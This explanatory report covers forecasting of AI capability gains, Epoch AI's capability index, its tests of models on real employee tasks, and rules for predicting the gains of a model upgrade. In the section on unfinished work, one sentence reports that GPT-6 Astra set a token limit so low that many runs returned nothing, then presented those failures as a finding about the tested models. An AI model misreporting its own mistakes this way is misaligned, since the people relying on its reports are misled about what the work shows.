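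OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 three months later. The model's gain was about as large as expected from its extra compute, so pretraining still worked, though OpenAI soon replaced GPT-4.5 with a cheaper model. Sutskever's narrow claim about pretraining has partly held up, because developers turned to other methods for most of their gains in 2025.

The broader conclusion, that AI progress was about to stall, was wrong. Models without reasoning had been improving by 6 points a year. Extending that trend from early 2025 would have given a forecast top score of about 146 for November 2026. o3 passed that level in April 2025, and Fable 5.2 scored 28 points above it. This is the clearest failure of trend extrapolation, because the earlier scores gave no sign of what reasoning training would add.

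Altman was right that capabilities would keep rising, though at first larger pretraining runs contributed little. Pretraining has since regained some of its importance. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but has not said how much each contributed.

### What could slow or speed the trend

Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If training runs grew 2.5-fold a year, the extra compute would add only 2 to 5 points a year at the Llama 3.1 rates. To sustain gains of 14 points a year, developers would have to get the rest from better algorithms, reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

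Reinforcement learning may yield smaller gains once it uses as much compute as pretraining, as Ord expects, but the index's growth did not slow in 2026.

Energy and data could also become limits. In 2024, Epoch AI found that electric power and chip production would constrain training runs up to 2030 more tightly than the supply of training data. It still expected runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP to be possible by 2030, roughly 500 times its estimate for GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning, however, could run short of suitable problems.

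AI could also speed up its own development. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures forecasters, combines three ways of predicting when AI will automate coding, giving the most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding work. In its data, the extra speed (uplift minus one) grows roughly as a power of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as additional compute. For example, if a tenfold increase in effective compute tripled the extra speed, an uplift of 1.5 would become 2.5. Faster coding would help produce better algorithms, which could make the trend steeper.

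Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2's score is one data point, so it may not be the start of such a bend. A refitted scale or ordinary variation between models could account for much of the excess.

### High scores and unfinished work

Epoch AI also tests models on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart report that for the October round, Epoch's researchers chose 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help.

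Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), meeting 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's house style.

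The November round included the top two models on the index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in that round met the standard for employees.

This is better evidence about finished work than a benchmark average, but it covers only a few tasks at one research organisation. The test also becomes harder as models improve. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and now partly automates that step. Scores can therefore stay below 100 per cent even as models improve.

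### Rules for the next release

On a broad index, a forecaster can give the next model in a line about a 90% chance of beating its predecessor. This applies only within a tier, since a new middle-tier model often scores below the family's older flagship. The expected gain is about 14 points per year since the last release, or 2.3 points after two months and 7 after six. On the eleven upgrades from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 5, this rule was off by 1.5 points on average and by 4.1 at worst. Those errors are large compared with a typical gain of two or three points. They also slightly understate the error to expect in future forecasts, because the 14-point rate comes from the same period.

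Forecasting the gain on a particular benchmark also requires the old model's score and how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI calculates that a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. At the current pace, that improvement takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. If the old model scores 50 per cent, a gain of 3 ECI points should add about 6 percentage points on WeirdML and 15 on ARC-AGI.

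Real scores vary around these expectations, and Epoch AI's method starts by assuming that they typically vary by about 10 percentage points. If both models' scores vary independently by that much, the newer model has about a 66 per cent chance of scoring higher on WeirdML and an 86 per cent chance on ARC-AGI. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 8 of the 11 tests reported by Toloka and by Xu and Wu, which fits this range. A benchmark can no longer show much of a gain once scores pass about 95 per cent.

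Using an index for the relevant field also helps. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, compared with 167 for Fable 5.1 on the latter. A buyer who wanted a model for programming could have chosen the wrong one from the overall ranking.

For judging what an upgrade will add on a customer's own task, the old model's success rate is more useful than the size of the index gain. If the old model almost always succeeds, the upgrade can add little and can still break something. Fable 5.2 scores five points higher than Opus 5.5 on ECI, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds it not appreciably better for most everyday purposes and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

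The gain can be large on work that the old model usually fails. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 completed 15.8 per cent of a set of paid freelance projects to a standard clients would accept, compared with 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects with a lead of less than five ECI points. But GPT-5.5 completed only 6.3 per cent, despite scoring a point above Opus 4.8 on the index, so the index did not rank the three models correctly on these projects.

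A customer should therefore run both models several times on saved examples of real work before the old one is retired. Xu and Wu found that even where the average improved, the newer model did reliably worse on 4 to 8 per cent of questions. If the customer's prompts behave similarly, 8 to 16 out of 200 would need rewriting or a different model.
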